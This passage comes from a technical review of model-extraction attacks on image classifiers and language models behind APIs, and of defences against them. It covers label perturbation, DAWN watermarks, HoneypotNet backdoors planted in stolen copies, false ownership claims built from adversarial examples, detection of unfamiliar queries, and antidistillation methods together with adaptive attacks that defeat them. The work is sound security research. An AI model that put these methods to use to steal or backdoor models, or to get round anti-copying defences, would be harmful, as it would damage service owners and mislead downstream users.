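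The defence still made a precise copy expensive. Getting the copy's direction vector within a distance of 0.1 of the original's took up to 10,000 queries, and getting it within 0.001 took about 10 million. At $0.0001 per query, the first copy costs up to $1 and the second about $1,000. But few thieves need the more precise copy. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, two linear classifiers 0.1 apart disagree on only about 3% of them.

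Nobody has shown that this result carries over to image classifiers, but an attacker with in-distribution photographs is in a similar position. They send ordinary pictures, most of which are easy to classify, rather than searching for the boundary. In the *ADS-C* experiments, only 2.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures were close to changing label. If a company randomised its answers for those pictures and half of the answers changed, 98.8% of the attacker's labels would stay the same.

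More elaborate rules have a similar problem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a bound that applies to any pattern of wrong labels. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate available, the attacker needs a number of labels roughly proportional to $(\nu+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, where $\nu$ is the share of returned labels that this candidate disagrees with. For $\varepsilon = 5\%$, raising $\nu$ from zero to 1% increases the number of labels needed by 20%, and raising $\nu$ to 10% triples it.

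If the company changes labels by a rule simple enough to learn, the copy makes the same mistakes as the service and is no worse than what customers pay for. If the rule is too irregular to learn, the attacker can treat the errors as noise. To harm the copy more than the service, the company needs errors that are rare among its customers' answers but cause a copy to misclassify many other pictures. The learned noise matrices come closest to doing this, though they work less well when the attacker has relevant pictures.

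### Changing one label in a hundred

Oliynyk and colleagues tested defences set to change about 1% of a classifier's answers, a rate that customers might accept. They assumed an interface that returns only top labels, so every perturbation directly harms the service. They consider label changes infeasible where safety or quality of service is crucial.

They tested two defences. One, which Grana proposed in 2020, slightly alters each picture before the target classifies it. The other, which Cao and Gong designed in 2017 against adversarial examples, classifies many slightly altered versions of a picture and returns the most common label. Both tend to change answers that were already uncertain, because a small alteration rarely changes the label of a clear picture of a dog.

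In most cases, the copies' performance fell by no more than 1%, while the company would have changed about 1% of the answers it gave customers. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that no current proactive defence (one that tries to prevent copying, not just detect it) can protect an image classifier from attacks that use only labels.

That conclusion is broad for evidence from two defences, neither of which selects its errors to mislead a copy. But most defences that do so need an interface that returns scores, not just labels. The result also fits the theory, in which changing 1% of labels at random raises the number of labels an attacker needs by about 2%.

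### Wrong labels as a mark

A few wrong labels do too little harm to stop a copy, but they may be enough to identify one. DAWN, the system that Szyller and colleagues propose, lets the attacker build a copy and tries to prove later where it came from. It works like this:

1. For each picture, the company computes a keyed hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same picture and secret key.
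2. If the first half of the hash falls below a threshold, the company uses the second half to shuffle the highest scores, so that a wrong class usually comes out on top. Otherwise the customer receives the true answer.
3. The company records the customer's altered pictures and their wrong labels, and publishes a time-stamped fingerprint of the record without revealing its contents.
4. If a suspicious service appears, a trusted judge sends it the altered pictures and counts how often it returns the recorded wrong labels.

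In the main tests, the judge required matches on more than half of the marked pictures. For a ten-class service with a million customers, the company needs 109 marked pictures per copy. If an unrelated classifier had a one in ten chance of matching each wrong label, its chance of matching more than half of them would be less than one in $10^{25}$. An accurate classifier should match even less often, since it usually gives the right label.

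Changing the labels causes few errors for customers. To protect the CIFAR-10 classifier against an attacker with 100,000 queries, the company has to change about one answer in 900, which lowers accuracy from 94.7% to 94.6%. Across six classifiers, the rate of changed answers ranged from 0.03% to 0.43%.

Szyller and colleagues tested the marks on ResNet-34 copies made with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. They also tested an attacker who used the first copy to label another 100,000 photographs and trained a second copy on those labels.

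| Target | First copy's accuracy | Marks in first copy | Second copy's accuracy | Marks in second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 97.72% | 100% | 97.30% | 17.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.41% | 100% | 84.85% | 11.88% |
| Objects (256 classes) | 71.98% | 93.54% | 70.95% | 9.67% |

(The paper also gives 72.54% for the marks in the first traffic-sign copy, which is still enough to pass the test.)

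Copying the copy removed the evidence without any further queries to the company. It lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by about one point or less on the other two tasks. The marks disappear because each is an isolated exception that the first copy does not repeat for new pictures. Szyller and colleagues acknowledge that DAWN cannot protect against an attacker with unlimited natural pictures. When the attacker started with only a few, the second copy was much less accurate, at 37.8% on CIFAR-10. The defence therefore works best where pictures are hard to collect, as with medical scans.

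Training methods that discourage memorising also weaken the evidence. For copies that memorise only about a quarter of the marks, Szyller and colleagues suggest that the judge accept a match rate of 20%. With 250 marked pictures and ten classes, their formula gives an unrelated classifier a chance of about 1.6 in a million of reaching that rate. A match is therefore strong evidence if the company already suspects one customer. But if the judge compares the classifier with the records of a million customers, one or two of those records could match by chance.

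The attacker can also look for marks before training. *DynaMarks* (2022) points out that DAWN is vulnerable if the attacker sends several similar pictures and only one of them gets a false label. To counter this, DAWN proposes computing the hash from features that barely change when the picture changes slightly. In a separate test of this method on handwritten digits, small alterations left both the marking decision and the target's label unchanged for over 85% of marked pictures. The main experiments hashed the exact picture instead.

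### What can a mark prove?

At best, a match shows that someone trained the suspect classifier on answers given to a particular account. DAWN gives the same picture the same answer whichever account sends it, so a thief who splits queries among several accounts still collects the marks. The company then needs more marks to identify each account, however. DAWN can't detect a copy kept for private use, because the judge has to be able to query the copy.

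A match is also poor evidence if the accuser might be dishonest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed how a company could falsely accuse the owner of an independently trained classifier of copying. Szyller and Asokan, two of DAWN's inventors, worked on the paper.

The dishonest company works out which wrong labels its secret key would assign to some pictures. It then alters each picture slightly until its own classifier gives that wrong label. These adversarial examples often fool other classifiers trained for the same task. The company registers the altered pictures as if a customer had sent them, and waits for a competitor to release a classifier. It doesn't need to know anything about the competitor's model in advance, so a time stamp doesn't expose the fraud.

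More than 88% of the slightly altered pictures passed DAWN's hash check, and the accuser can discard the rest. Liu and colleagues succeeded with false claims against every scheme they tested, and against the commercial model behind Amazon Rekognition. To rely on DAWN in a dispute, a judge would need separate proof that the customer sent the marked pictures, such as queries that carry the customer's digital signature.

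### Hiding a weakness in the copy

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, try to give every copy a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes it answer with a chosen class whenever a particular patch of pixels appears in a picture. The company shapes its ordinary answers so that a network trained on them becomes sensitive to the patch, even though the thief never receives a picture containing it.

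To do this, the company replaces the last layer of its classifier and trains the new layer in 30 rounds. In each round, it trains a small simulated copy on the classifier's answers and searches for a patch that pushes the copy towards the chosen class. It then adjusts the new layer to keep its answers to normal pictures close to the original ones, while also making it respond to the patch. For CIFAR-10, the patch is a 6 by 6 pixel square in a 32 by 32 pixel picture.

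The researchers tested five attacks with 30,000 ImageNet queries each. These are the results for the Knockoff Nets attack:

| Target | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, HoneypotNet | Patch worked, no defence | Patch worked, HoneypotNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.96% | 82.28% | 12.47% | 59.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.66% | 50.59% | 0.90% | 85.71% |
| Birds | 61.25% | 60.04% | 0.14% | 78.31% |
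| Objects (256 classes) | 73.25% | 69.03% | 0.47% | 79.13% |

Most of the 12.47% for CIFAR-10 would occur without the patch, because a tenth of the test pictures already belong to the chosen class. Across all five attacks, the patch worked on 57% to 92% of pictures. It worked even on copies made by an attack that used only top labels, so hiding or ignoring the scores doesn't remove the backdoor.

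The copies lost at most 4.7 points of accuracy on normal pictures. Wang and colleagues intend the copies to remain useful, since a thief who notices nothing wrong is more likely to release one. The company can then query the released copy with patched pictures to support a claim of theft, or use the patch to make it fail. Wang and colleagues argue that this threat would deter thieves, but the thief's customers would receive the wrong answers.

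Pruning suspicious neurons didn't remove the backdoor, and a detection method couldn't distinguish pictures with the patch from normal ones. The backdoor might also survive better than DAWN's marks if the copy is itself copied, because it spreads through ordinary answers rather than memorised exceptions, but the paper doesn't report that test.

The method also creates a risk for the company, because the layer that answers customers responds to the patch too. Anyone who discovered the patch could use it against the original service. The patch is also a kind of adversarial example, so a dishonest company might find one that fools independent classifiers, much as Liu and colleagues did with other schemes.

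All of the attackers sent ImageNet photographs to the service. An attacker with in-distribution pictures would train the copy on different answers, and the copy might learn the backdoor less reliably if those answers were closer to the true labels.

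## Do defences that mislead only unfamiliar queries stop an attacker with familiar ones?

A wrong label harms the attacker and the honest customer alike if both send the same kind of picture. In many of the experiments described so far, however, the attacker sent general ImageNet photographs to a classifier of birds or traffic signs. A company that could recognise such queries could give false answers only to those, with almost no harm to its customers.

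### Adaptive Misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi noticed that the attacks published by 2019 all relied on pictures unlike the target's training data, and that a classifier is usually less confident about such pictures. Their defence, Adaptive Misinformation, works like this:

1. The target classifier $f$ computes its scores for the query $x$, and the company notes the highest one, $p_{\max}$.
2. If $p_{\max}$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the query counts as familiar. Otherwise it counts as unfamiliar.
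3. A second network, the misinformation model $m$, computes false scores for the same query.
4. The company returns a blend of the two:

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\, m(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(p_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, which makes the blend almost a switch. With a threshold of 0.70, a top score of 0.71 gives $\alpha = 0.00005$, and the customer receives the true scores. A top score of 0.69 gives $\alpha = 0.99995$, and the customer receives the false scores.

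Both networks need special training. An ordinary classifier can give one class a very high score even when a picture belongs to none of its classes, so the company also trains the target to give every class the same score on a set of unrelated pictures. It trains the misinformation model on its own labelled pictures, with the loss $-\log(1-m_y(x))$, where $y$ is the true class. This loss is small when the true class gets a low score, so the model learns to label a picture of a dog as something else.

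In the main tests, the attacker made 50,000 queries with pictures from another dataset, such as CIFAR-100 pictures for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that their defence lowered the copies' accuracy by up to 40% and the service's by less than 0.5%. In their most striking comparison, on a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the copy reached only 14.3% accuracy under their defence, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning. But both defences lowered that service's accuracy by about seven points, from 98.2% to about 91%.

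Customers lose accuracy because some of their own pictures fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold catches more of an attacker's queries, but also more of the customers'. An attacker with in-distribution pictures gets false answers at the same rate as customers, so if the company wrongly flags 4% of honest queries, it also flags about 4% of this attacker's. The formula in the previous section implies that wrong labels on 4% of pictures, spread evenly over ten classes, raise the number of labels an attacker needs by about 10%. This estimate is rough because the flagged pictures would be the unclear ones, not a random sample.

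Kariyappa and Qureshi also consider an attacker who keeps only the confident answers, which are more likely to be true. They suggest making the two networks' confidence look alike, and point out that such an attacker would still need many more queries because few would get a true answer. With in-distribution pictures, however, most queries do get a true answer.

### An ensemble that disagrees on unfamiliar pictures

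*Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) defends a deep neural network (DNN) without a detector. The company trains five classifiers together. All five learn the right labels for the company's own pictures, but they are penalised for giving similar scores on a set of unrelated pictures. For each query, a secret rule picks one of the five, and the company returns that classifier's scores unaltered. Two similar but unfamiliar pictures can then get unrelated answers, and a copy trained on such answers does not learn a sensible boundary between the classes.

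Customers barely notice the defence, because the five classifiers mostly agree on familiar pictures. Accuracy fell by half a point on CIFAR-10 and by at most 0.04 points on the other four datasets.

One attack in the tests started from a few in-distribution pictures and altered them repeatedly to make more. The table compares it with an attack that used a different dataset.

| Target | Attacker's queries | Copy, no defence | Copy, ensemble |
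|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | pictures of clothing | 90.18% | 51.34% |
| Handwritten digits | altered digits | 88.48% | 79.04% |
| Clothing | handwritten digits | 34.76% | 15.28% |
| Clothing | altered pictures of clothing | 73.28% | 72.34% |

The defence lowered the copy's accuracy by 19.5 points when the attacker sent digits to the clothing classifier, but by less than one point when the attacker sent altered clothing. Kariyappa and colleagues say this may be because altered in-distribution pictures don't make the five classifiers disagree much. Unaltered pictures should make them disagree even less. The comparison works only for these simple tasks, because on CIFAR-10 the altered pictures produced a poor copy (22% accuracy) with or without the defence.

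An attacker without relevant pictures can also weaken the ensemble by sending five heavily altered versions of each picture and averaging the answers. This raised the accuracy of the flower copy from 30.15% to 54.78%. It raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-100 copy from 41.16% to 50.98%, close to the 53.04% that copy reached with no defence. Averaging made the CIFAR-10 copy less accurate.

### The assumption about the attacker

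Both defences depend on the attacker lacking relevant pictures, which is why *Isolation and Induction* (2023), a paper about another defence, groups them together. Kariyappa and Qureshi correctly argue that someone with a labelled dataset from the target's distribution could train their own classifier, but the attacker in this report has only unlabelled pictures.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, go further and call stealing "unnecessary" for anyone with enough samples from the original training distribution. That is nearly true when labels are cheap, as with animals and vehicles, but not when only experts can label the data, as with medical scans.

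Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, still assume that the structure of an attacker's queries will look unfamiliar. Their defence protects graph neural networks, which classify data made of connected items, such as social networks, and it perturbs the answer only when a query's structure looks unfamiliar. *ADS-C*, published a month earlier, calls it futile to rely on this assumption against attackers with in-distribution data.

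### How well can a company recognise unfamiliar queries?

Detection gets harder as the attacker's images become more similar to the target's, as a filter built by Atli and colleagues in 2019 shows. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to distinguish the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They then tested the filter on new images of both kinds.

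| Target | Thief's ImageNet queries caught | Honest queries let through |
|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% |
| Birds | 93% | 93% |
| Objects (256 classes) | 63% | 56% |

The filter did little better than chance on the 256 kinds of object, 42% of which are also ImageNet classes. Atli and colleagues also tested three existing detectors, and two did better, catching 87% and 88% of the thief's queries while letting through the same 56% of honest ones. But few companies would accept turning away 44% of their customers' queries. When Atli and colleagues set the three detectors to let through 95% of honest queries, the detectors caught only 5% to 13% of the thief's.

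A company that detects a thief's queries can ruin the copy. When Atli and colleagues shuffled the scores in every answer to the thief, the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 2.9%, and the object classifier copy's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 29.6%. But this assumes that the company catches every query, and the filter missed 37% of the thief's queries to the object classifier.

They concede that any such filter can only guess when queries are in-distribution. They consider an attacker with such queries realistic, because public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply unlabelled data in almost any field. They conclude that a service selling large numbers of cheap queries can't stop this attacker.

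Mei and colleagues tried to improve detection by judging accounts instead of single pictures. The company keeps a summary of each account's latest queries, sorts them by predicted class, and compares the average and spread of each class with those of its training pictures. If they differ too much, the company sends the account random labels. This reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy made with CIFAR-100 pictures from 87.11% to 10.29%, about the same as guessing, without reducing accuracy for customers.

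Real customers' pictures won't match the training data exactly, so Mei and colleagues also tested their method with honest customers who sent pictures from STL-10, a different collection with nearly the same classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of these customers' queries, the method accepted only 1.07% of the thief's CIFAR-100 queries. An ordinary confidence threshold accepted 57.8%.

However, the attacker in the 2018 *Copycat CNN* experiment also used STL-10, and copied a CIFAR-10 classifier to within 5.3 points of its accuracy. A detector that accepts honest customers' pictures when they differ slightly from the training data also accepts an attacker's problem-domain data.

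Mei and colleagues tested one attacker who adapts, by hiding unrelated pictures among in-distribution ones. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures making up a tenth of the queries, the copy reached 89.27% without the defence and 25.88% with it. A copy trained on the 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures alone reached 70.77%. Mei and colleagues count the defence as a success because adding unrelated pictures no longer helps the attacker. But the result also means that an attacker with relevant pictures would do better to send only those. Better training could also improve the copy. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 88.73% by fine-tuning a pre-trained network on 5,000 original pictures.

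### Plausible false answers

Shafran and colleagues used false answers to find out how much attackers depend on what they learn from unfamiliar queries. They call their system a benchmark rather than a defence, though it works much like Adaptive Misinformation.

They illustrate this with a classifier that labels each point $(x,y)$ by its side of the line $y = ax$. Only points with $x$ between 20 and 80 matter for the task, but the same line continues from 0 to 100. An attacker can therefore query anywhere in that range and needs to find only one parameter, the slope $a$.

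If the company uses a different line on each side of the region that matters, the whole boundary has 1 + 4 = 5 parameters, because each new line has its own slope and intercept. With two new lines on each side, it has 1 + 8 = 9. Shafran and colleagues put the minimum number of queries at 2, 6 and 10 for boundaries with 1, 5 and 9 parameters. An attacker who doesn't know which region matters has to learn all the lines, but one who can sample points between 20 and 80 still needs to learn only the original slope.

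For real classifiers, they wanted false answers that looked like true ones, so they recorded the target's logits for training pictures of each class and fitted a statistical model that could generate similar logits. They then used a pre-trained network to group each class's pictures into five clusters, and assigned each cluster a different class at random.

When the target's confidence in a query falls below a threshold, the system finds the nearest cluster and generates scores for the class assigned to it. A house number that resembles one cluster of trucks might come back as a confident "frog", and one that resembles another cluster as a confident "ship". (Because the system generates new scores each time, an attacker could expose the false answers by sending a query twice, unless the company fixed the answer for each picture.)

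The random assignment matters most for genuine pictures that fall below the threshold. Without it, an unclear photograph of a dog would land near a cluster of dogs and get the right label, and the attacker could learn something about the real boundary from that label. The system therefore prevents leaks partly by giving honest customers wrong answers.

False answers removed much of what attackers gained from unfamiliar queries, and made some copies worse than if the attacker had sent only in-distribution pictures. Attackers with little data could lose the most, because they relied most on unfamiliar queries. An attacker with half of the training pictures gained almost nothing from these queries even when the answers were true, and could avoid any harm by not sending them.

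The effect was weaker for some text queries. Sentences from Wikipedia and random strings of real words share much of their vocabulary with the target's data, so the target was often confident about them and the system let them through.

A confidence threshold also had trouble with random noise. The CIFAR-10 target gave 59% of random pictures a top score above 0.90, so Shafran and colleagues softened its scores with a temperature of 2 before applying the threshold. This caught almost all the noise, but also many honest queries:

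| Threshold | Honest queries answered falsely | Accuracy for customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 0.90 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.95 | 40.5% | 60.4% |

Without softening, a threshold of 0.90 affected only 4.7% of honest queries and left accuracy at 93.2%.

The linear example shows the reasoning behind the paper's claim, mentioned in the first section, that a defence can stop the strongest attacker only by corrupting in-distribution answers. This attacker sends only in-distribution queries, so false answers to other queries have no effect. At the higher thresholds, the system begins to corrupt in-distribution answers too, but few customers would pay for a service that is 60% accurate.

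### A defence without the assumption

The developers of *MISLEADER* (2025) agree that companies can't rely on thieves sending unfamiliar pictures, and they designed a defence that treats every query alike. The company replaces the target $f$ with a new model $d$, trained against a simulated copy $g$:

$$\min_d \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,L\big(f(x),d(x)\big) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \tilde P}\,L\big(g(x),d(x)\big)$$

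Here $P$ is the distribution of the company's own data and $L$ measures disagreement. The first term keeps $d$ close to the target on ordinary pictures. The second favours a $d$ that is hard to imitate on $\tilde P$, a stand-in for the thief's queries made by cropping, flipping, distorting or recolouring the company's training pictures. Maximising over $g$ makes the simulated copy imitate $d$ as closely as possible. In practice, the company trains the two models in turn, and the weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

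It does this for three networks with different architectures and returns the average of their scores. In the tests, an attacker copied a single defended network best by using the same architecture, so combining three architectures should make copying harder.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, *MISLEADER* | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, *MISLEADER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated queries, scores | 87.36% | 40.70% | 58.72% | 15.28% |
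| Generated queries, top labels | 84.67% | 71.04% | 72.57% | 55.82% |
| Real pictures (Knockoff Nets) | 85.39% | 54.85% | 53.04% | 28.76% |

The service's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.91% to 95.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.71% to 78.15% on CIFAR-100, probably because averaging several networks tends to cancel some of their errors. But the company needs more computing power, because it has to train three networks and run all of them on every query.

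The paper doesn't appear to test in-distribution queries. It describes the real pictures in the last row as similar to the target's training data. But the copies' accuracies without a defence match, to the last digit, those of Kariyappa and colleagues, whose attacker sent CIFAR-100 pictures to the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 pictures to the CIFAR-100 classifier. One theorem assumes that the attacker's queries come from the company's own distribution, but it only limits how far the training objective, measured on a finite sample, can be from its true value. It doesn't limit the accuracy of a copy.

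The paper does not test attackers who adapt to the defence, and leaves this for future work. The attack that used only top labels is a partial substitute for such a test, and the defence was much less effective against it.

An attacker with unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures could probably train a good copy of a classifier defended by *MISLEADER*. The defended service labels 95.46% of new pictures correctly, so the attacker would get slightly more accurate labels from it than from the undefended target. The roughly 4.5% of labels that are wrong would spoil a copy trained on the top labels only if those errors were unusually damaging.

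### Which attackers are worth deterring?

Defenders can reply that they don't need to stop every attacker. An attacker with no relevant data has the most to gain from stealing, because they avoid both collecting and labelling pictures. Shafran and colleagues argue that uninformative answers to unfamiliar queries force such an attacker to collect in-distribution data. Kariyappa and Qureshi add that an attacker who makes up for poor pictures with more queries is easier to catch by other means.

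For the ten-class photograph service, such a defence has a modest benefit. Labelling 50,000 unrelated photographs costs $50 at Amazon's price of $0.001 per picture, so a defence that spoils those answers blocks a cheap attack. But the attacker can download photographs of animals and vehicles just as easily, and Shafran and colleagues themselves treat collecting them as practically free.

The reply is stronger for medical scans, which are expensive to obtain. An outsider with only everyday photographs would have little chance against a filter like the one Atli and colleagues built, which caught 99% of such queries to the retina classifier. But a rival imaging company may already hold thousands of unlabelled scans and face high prices for expert labels. It would have a strong reason to steal the labels, and these defences would give it unaltered answers.

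## Do the same limits hold for language models behind an API?

Customers use a commercial language model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it text (a prompt) and receive text back. The company selling the model can't assume that thieves lack familiar inputs, because anyone can type a realistic question, and a thief's request for help with a data analysis looks like anyone else's.

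In *Thieves on Sesame Street* (2020), Krishna and colleagues extended model extraction from images to language by copying text classifiers and question-answering systems built on BERT. They fine-tuned another pre-trained network on those systems' answers. Even random sequences of words worked as queries, with some adjustment for each task, and they could make a copy only slightly worse than the original for a few hundred dollars.

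A model that writes whole paragraphs can also be treated as a classifier. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is the response, the attacker trains the copy $g$ to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log g(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

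Training a copy on a language model's responses is usually called distillation. It applies the top-label loss from the section on fine-tuning to each token, so a 500-token response supplies 500 labels. The token probabilities correspond to a classifier's confidence scores. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, many companies used to return these probabilities but have since restricted them because they help with extraction.

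Language models are only partly comparable to classifiers. A photograph of a dog has one right label, but most questions have many good answers, so fidelity in the earlier sense means little. The attacker usually wants to copy only a few abilities, such as programming, and prompts that draw out those abilities are harder to produce in bulk than ordinary questions.

An attacker may use stolen text for only the first stage of training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training small models on mathematics. One is distillation, in which the small model learns from a stronger model's solutions. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training favours the attempts that reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and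 distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. An attacker therefore needs only text that gives reinforcement learning a better start, even if training on that text alone wouldn't produce a close copy.

### What companies and governments report

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public accusation from a company. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

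| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily make. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Anthropic says it identified the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. Its post doesn't include the underlying records.

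OpenAI also accused DeepSeek that month of using distillation to "free-ride" on its models, in a memo to US lawmakers described in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). In April, the White House science office also found that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026).

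In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

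In the advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so either the dates or the list of models must be wrong.

The accusations are also disputed. Javaheri and colleagues write that allegations made against DeepSeek at the start of 2025 were "later rebutted", citing the company's own paper in *Nature* among their sources. The allegations resurfaced in 2026.

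The training may be lawful even if the accounts are accurate. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that copyright is a poor basis for challenging it. American courts require a human author, so a model's output may have no copyright to infringe, and copyright doesn't protect methods or functional processes. This argument doesn't settle whether a company broke a contract or committed fraud to get access. Anthropic accuses the three companies of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. Both Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself.

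### Making text harder to learn from

Language models that solve hard problems usually write out their reasoning before the final answer. This reasoning, called a trace, is valuable training data, and most defences try to spoil it while keeping the final answer correct.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed the defence that *ADS-C* later adapted for image classifiers. The company applies the same kind of penalty to each possible next token as the model writes. If $p_k$ is the target's probability for token $k$, the company draws from

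$$q_k \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_k}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta_k\right), \qquad \Delta_k = \frac{\log s_k(\theta+\epsilon g) - \log s_k(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $s_k(\theta)$ is the probability a small surrogate model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the token. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the surrogate's loss on a chosen task, such as mathematics, so moving the weights a small step $\epsilon$ along $g$ makes the surrogate worse at that task.

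Ideally, the company would train the surrogate on each token in the vocabulary and measure how much its loss rose, but that would take a separate training step for every token. For small training steps, the rise is proportional to the inner product of $g$ and the gradient of $\log s_k$. That inner product is also the rate at which $\log s_k$ changes as the weights move along $g$, so the company can compute $g$ once and then needs only two passes through the surrogate at each step.

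Suppose the target is solving a word problem and gives the next word "multiply" a probability of 0.80, "add" 0.15 and an irrelevant word 0.05. If $\tau$ is 1 and the values of $\lambda\Delta$ for these words are −0.5, 0 and 2, their new probabilities are 0.48, 0.15 and 0.37, so the irrelevant word now appears more than a third of the time.

Savani and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When the target was still right 70% of the time, a small model trained on its traces did worse than the same model without distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes all of the target's choices more random, had this effect only when the target's accuracy fell to 20%. But even at 70%, a customer would get more than twice as many wrong answers as without the defence, since Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured the undefended target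 at 87%.

The text also becomes harder to read. In one published example at about 71% accuracy, the trace repeats the word "fiber", includes a statement that the model can't help with sales calculations, and then ends with a correct solution.

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead retrains the target's last layer. The training keeps the model's answers accurate while pushing its reasoning, but not the tokens of its final answer, away from what small surrogate models would predict. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for one target and two small copies. The first two tests cover mathematics, and the others cover science and common sense.

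| Test | Defended target | Llama-3.2-1B copy | Gemma-3-1B copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The baseline for these losses is unclear, because the paper describes it in one place as a copy of the undefended target and in another as the original small model. The defence also works only within a narrow range of strengths. A third of the default strength gave only modest protection, and about three times the default reduced the performance of both the target and the copy to nearly zero.

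Accuracy on final answers doesn't measure the harm to a customer who reads the reasoning. Li and colleagues say the typical defended trace is coherent but full of expressions of doubt and repeated checks. They also show a rare failure in which the reasoning is a meaningless mixture of languages but the answer is still right. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this "anti-distillation hacking" and proposes a method meant to keep the reasoning fluent.

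Other methods edit the reasoning trace after the model has written it and leave the final answer unchanged. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the trace, and reports success against copies with up to 32 billion weights. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) delete a few influential sentences, starting with those in which the model plans, checks its work or expresses doubt. Such sentences shape the reasoning but add few facts about the problem, so the trace stays readable without them. They report that this consistently weakened copies of two target models. They designed the method partly because an attacker can easily spot and discard the garbled text that the earlier defences produce.

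### What an adaptive attacker recovers

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* examines how well Antidistillation Sampling protects against slightly more careful attackers. The attacker had 5,231 GSM8K questions, and the researchers considered only settings where the target kept at least 70% accuracy. Deleting repeated passages from the traces made the copy better than an undistilled model at all of these settings, and it requires no extra queries or knowledge of the defence.

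The attacker can also ask again when an answer is wrong. At the three weakest settings, allowing two queries per question restored almost all of the copy's accuracy. For stronger settings, the researchers allowed the attacker as many queries as an honest customer would need to get a right answer to each question. If the target were right 70% of the time on every question, this would be $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ queries per question, or about 7,500 in all. With this allowance, the copy recovered almost completely. A stronger defence makes honest customers retry more often, so under this rule the attacker also gets more queries.

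This attack works only if the attacker can recognise a wrong answer. That is easy for problems with known solutions and for programs that can be run, but much harder for legal advice or essays.

Allouah and colleagues tested an attacker who makes no further queries but gives more weight to the more useful traces. The attacker estimates the value $v$ of each trace by how much a training step on it would improve the copy on held-out problems, then weights the trace by $e^{\eta v}$, so a repetitive trace gets little weight.

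They also show that the company's best defence, for a given limit on how far its text may drift from the original, is to multiply the probability of each response by $e^{-\lambda v}$. Antidistillation Sampling approximates this rule. If $\pi$ is the original distribution of responses to a prompt, the attacker who reweights the defended responses trains on

$$\pi(y)\,e^{-\lambda v(y)}\,e^{\eta v(y)} = \pi(y)\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)v(y)},$$

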